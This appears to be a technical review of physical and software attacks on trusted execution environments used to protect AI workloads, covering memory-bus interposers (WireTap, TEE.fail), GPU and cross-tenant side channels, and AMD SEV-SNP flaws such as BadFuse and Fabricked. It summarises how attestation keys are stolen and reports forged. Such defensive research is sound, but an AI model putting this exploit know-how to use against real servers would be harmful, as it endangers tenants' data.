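Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second address. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the attack sets this up while the server is running, which evades checks made at start-up.

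WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, records encrypted data on its way to memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack obtained a key for signing SGX attestation reports in under 45 minutes.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the WireTap attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built their equipment from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

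| Attack | Hardware | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Servers with DDR4 memory | Low-cost interposer | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key that signs SGX reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from a program in an AMD CVM |

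WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way server CPUs encrypt memory. TDX and SEV-SNP do not keep a version number for each block, so the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues worked out the signing key by watching for repeated ciphertext while the processor signed a report. The original SGX avoided this weakness, but Intel changed the design so that enclaves could use up to about a terabyte of memory.

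AMD's newest processors hide a CVM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which stops software from looking for patterns in it but does not stop someone with an interposer.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Both teams that published detailed Blackwell benchmarks used Xeon 6 servers, so the weakness affects CPUs that tenants would use with NVIDIA's recent GPUs. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, could not fix the encryption.

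### How a stolen CPU key undermines the GPU

Chuang and colleagues used dstack, Phala's software for running containers in TDX, to test the effect on GPUs. They ran a chatbot interface and a programming tool outside any enclave and passed NVIDIA's attestation using a report from a GPU in another computer.

This attack used an accurate report from a real GPU elsewhere, without breaking the GPU or exposing NVIDIA's keys. The tenant relies on software in the CVM to confirm that the report came from the GPU attached to it. With a stolen Intel key, an attacker can present an ordinary program as a CVM and have it falsely confirm the report's origin.

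Linking the CPU and GPU reports more tightly would not solve this on its own. The CVM is one end of the encrypted session with the GPU, so whoever controls the CVM has the session keys.

An attacker who steals a key from one CPU can use it to sign false attestation reports on any other. Even if a provider guards its servers well, its tenants therefore need proof that a report came from one of those servers and not from an attacker using a key stolen elsewhere.

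### Vendors' replies and product claims

Intel said it still considers physical attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. AMD took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits members of the team behind Battering RAM.

Product descriptions often sound broader. According to Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), Intel, AMD and NVIDIA assure customers that data stays safe even if an attacker has taken over the server's operating system. Asad and Grunseid describe prompts and weights as protected whenever they are on the CPU, the GPU or the links between them. NVIDIA promotes Confidential Bare Metal as keeping the provider outside the trusted area.

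These claims are reasonable if the provider attacks only through software. But the provider also owns the building, so a threat model that excludes physical attacks still requires the tenant to trust the provider not to open the server. Chuang and colleagues write, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

That trust may be justified at a large cloud company. The Ritual employee's essay describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and argues that an interposer attack there would involve too many people to be easily kept secret. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to promise protection from the host, and that the technology is meant to make it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data.

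Proof of location would address part of the problem. Chuang and colleagues suggest that tenants approve only particular CPUs known to be in secure buildings. According to the essay, Microsoft Azure signs a statement that a CVM is running in its cloud, but Google does not do this for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines. Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, for providers to sign such statements for individual CPUs, but the essay says the tools were not yet available. A provider's signature would expose an outsider's fake server, but it would not stop a dishonest provider from tampering with a server it had endorsed.

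### Side channels on GPUs

The memory attacks reach the GPU only through the CPU, but others have studied accelerators directly. Gu and colleagues cite work from before confidential mode in which researchers reconstructed deep-learning models by recording traffic on memory and PCIe connections. Encryption now hides the contents of that traffic.

Gu and colleagues examined six routes between the CVM and an H100 in confidential mode and found a leak or weakness in five, though some were low-risk. They could not assess the sixth, which runs on closed software. The weaknesses they found exposed information about transfers, not weights or prompts. They recommend hiding transfer sizes by making transfers take a constant time or adding random variation.

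NVLink can also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025) describes how one program can infer what another is doing from the other's effect on the links between GPUs. The researchers used this to tell apart 18 scientific and deep-learning programs. The leak also crossed between virtual machines on Google Cloud, where they identified characters in a 3D graphics program with an F1 score above 88% (F1 counts both misses and false alarms).

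*NVBleed* suggests restricting access to performance counters and making the GPU's clock less precise. NVIDIA already disables the counters in confidential mode, which should remove one source of the leak. Encrypting NVLink would not hide delays from other traffic. A tenant with a whole server avoids the problem, but Blackwell tenants can share switches.

### Side channels between separate tenants

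Two tenants can affect each other even without NVLink, because their GPUs share CPU memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tenant could detect activity on a neighbour's GPU by timing its own memory reads. The attacker needed only an ordinary account and a GPU in the same server. The researchers tested RTX 6000 Ada and Blackwell workstation and server cards.

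They could estimate the length of a neighbouring language model's answers with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering from shortest to longest. They could also sometimes tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models give much shorter answers when they refuse. For one small model, they detected refusals with a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

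The attack had important limits:

- It worked on models that continually moved data from the GPU to CPU memory. A standard vLLM server that stored part of its KV cache there leaked nothing measurable in four tests.
- Requests had to arrive at least a couple of seconds apart. The attack could not separate answers that a server was generating at the same time.
- Even under suitable conditions, it worked on only about two-thirds of newly started servers.
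- It could not reliably detect refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, or by Mistral-7B, which refused only two of 22 requests.

A busy inference service is therefore a poor target. Song and colleagues did not test confidential mode. Encryption alone should not stop the leak, because the attacker measures delays rather than reading the data. Bounce buffers might change the signal, though, because it depends on how many different memory pages the victim uses.

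Placing tenants on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal. On a two-processor server, this can mean giving each tenant GPUs attached to a different processor. A tenant could ask the provider for this arrangement, although Song and colleagues did not measure how it affects performance.

### Leaks from the service itself

Some attacks need no access to the server. Song and colleagues cite work that recovered words from a language model's encrypted replies by analysing network traffic. They also describe SpliceLeak, in which a user recovers private text from another request by sending requests to the service and measuring the delay before the first token. An enclave does not prevent either attack, because the attacker observes the service from outside. A tenant can reduce the risk by sending replies in larger or padded pieces and by not sharing cached results between users.

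CVMs have side channels too, and prompts usually pass through a CVM before they reach the GPU. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool researchers built to trace a TDX machine's memory accesses down to single cache lines. AMD considers these techniques known and out of scope for its own processors, and advises programmers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that researchers have not systematically studied how language models' attention patterns, KV caches and speculative decoding leak information inside enclaves.

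### What it costs to hide side channels

*SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) measured the overhead of closing several side channels on an accelerator. It showed that memory traffic alone could reveal the boundaries between a neural network's layers, even when the data was encrypted. In the image-recognition network VGG16, the traffic also revealed how the accelerator had divided up a layer's work.

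SESAME gives each tenant private queues inside the accelerator, clears memory after use and can make memory traffic patterns independent of the data. The tenant chooses protections based on whether the model or the input is secret and whether other tenants use the accelerator at the same time.

The team built a prototype on a reprogrammable chip and tested it with VGG, ResNet and AlexNet models. The design stopped a program from distinguishing the networks' layers, which it could do before. The paper's introduction reports a slowdown of 3.96 to 29.2%, depending on the protection chosen, but its abstract gives a maximum of 34.87%. The design does not protect against power or electromagnetic measurements, and the prototype does not hide which memory addresses the accelerator uses.

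SESAME is most useful when tenants share one accelerator. NVIDIA's confidential mode avoids many of these leaks by giving each GPU to a single tenant, which slows work less but can leave part of the GPU idle. Hiding traffic outside the GPU would still add overhead. Song and colleagues made their attacker do no better than guessing by having the victim continually use 256 mebibytes of memory, but they did not measure how much this would slow a real service.

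### Software attacks on CPU enclaves

A dishonest provider that can break the CVM with software does not need an interposer. A successful software attack is a more serious failure of the CVM than a physical one, because a CVM is mainly meant to protect against a hostile hypervisor. Many of the flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026 affect AMD.

| Flaw | AMD processors affected | What a hostile host could do | AMD's response |
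|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign (2025) | Several generations | Load its own microcode | Updates; the attestation report shows the fix |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Corrupt the table that records which virtual machine owns each page | Firmware updates |
| StackWarp (2026) | Processors with SEV-SNP | Change a program's data or its order of execution | Updates |
| Fabricked (2026) | Some Zen 5 models | Corrupt the page-ownership table | Updates released or planned |
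| BadFuse (2026) | EPYC Milan (Zen 3) | Forge attestation reports for any firmware version | No further action |

The Fabricked attack redirects messages on the connections inside the processor while SEV-SNP starts up. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes the result as a possible loss of integrity and rates its severity 5.9 out of 10. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a host could also read a CVM's memory and forge attestation reports. A tenant whose main concern is secrecy could therefore underestimate the attack by relying on AMD's rating.

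Two related attacks, *BreakFAST* (2026) and *STALEUS*, exploit different flaws in the same connections, so a fix for Fabricked might not stop them. With *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) could read and change memory inside a CVM that had passed attestation. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* again describes the risk as a loss of integrity.

BadFuse is harder to fix. It extracts the secret seed from which AMD derives a chip's signing keys. Without opening the server, Shen and Qin used a known flaw in old firmware to run their own code on the processor's security chip and extract the seed. They could then forge reports for any firmware version.

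AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says firmware released in 2021 blocks the first step. AMD told Shen and Qin that BadFuse needed no action because it depends on that earlier flaw. The update protects a server whose provider keeps the firmware up to date, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect tenants from a dishonest provider, who could reinstall the old version. The safest response is to withhold keys from Milan servers, since a forged report can list patched firmware.

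Gu and colleagues cite research on Intel TDX vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2026, so the longer list of AMD flaws here does not show that Intel's enclaves are safer.

The BadAML attack uses tables describing the hardware, which a CVM's measurements can miss. The host gives the CVM these tables at startup, and they can contain small programs. Researchers showed that a malicious host could use them to run code inside the CVM. According to the Ritual employee's essay, TDX can measure the tables, but Google does not publish signed values for tenants to compare the measurements with.

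### What a tenant can check

A tenant can require a minimum firmware version before releasing a key and raise that minimum after each security update. AMD (2026) lists the values that a processor patched against the May 2026 flaws should show in its attestation report. AMD says that a CVM can confirm the EntrySign fix in the same way. The tenant should also check whether the CVM's measurements cover the tables that the host supplies.

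AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical-access attack on the security chip. AMD released updates for its main server processors in November and December 2025 and lists a status bit that identifies patched machines. No similar check can show whether someone has attached an interposer.

Tenants can verify less about the GPU. Its firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether an update fixes the weaknesses that Gu and colleagues reported.
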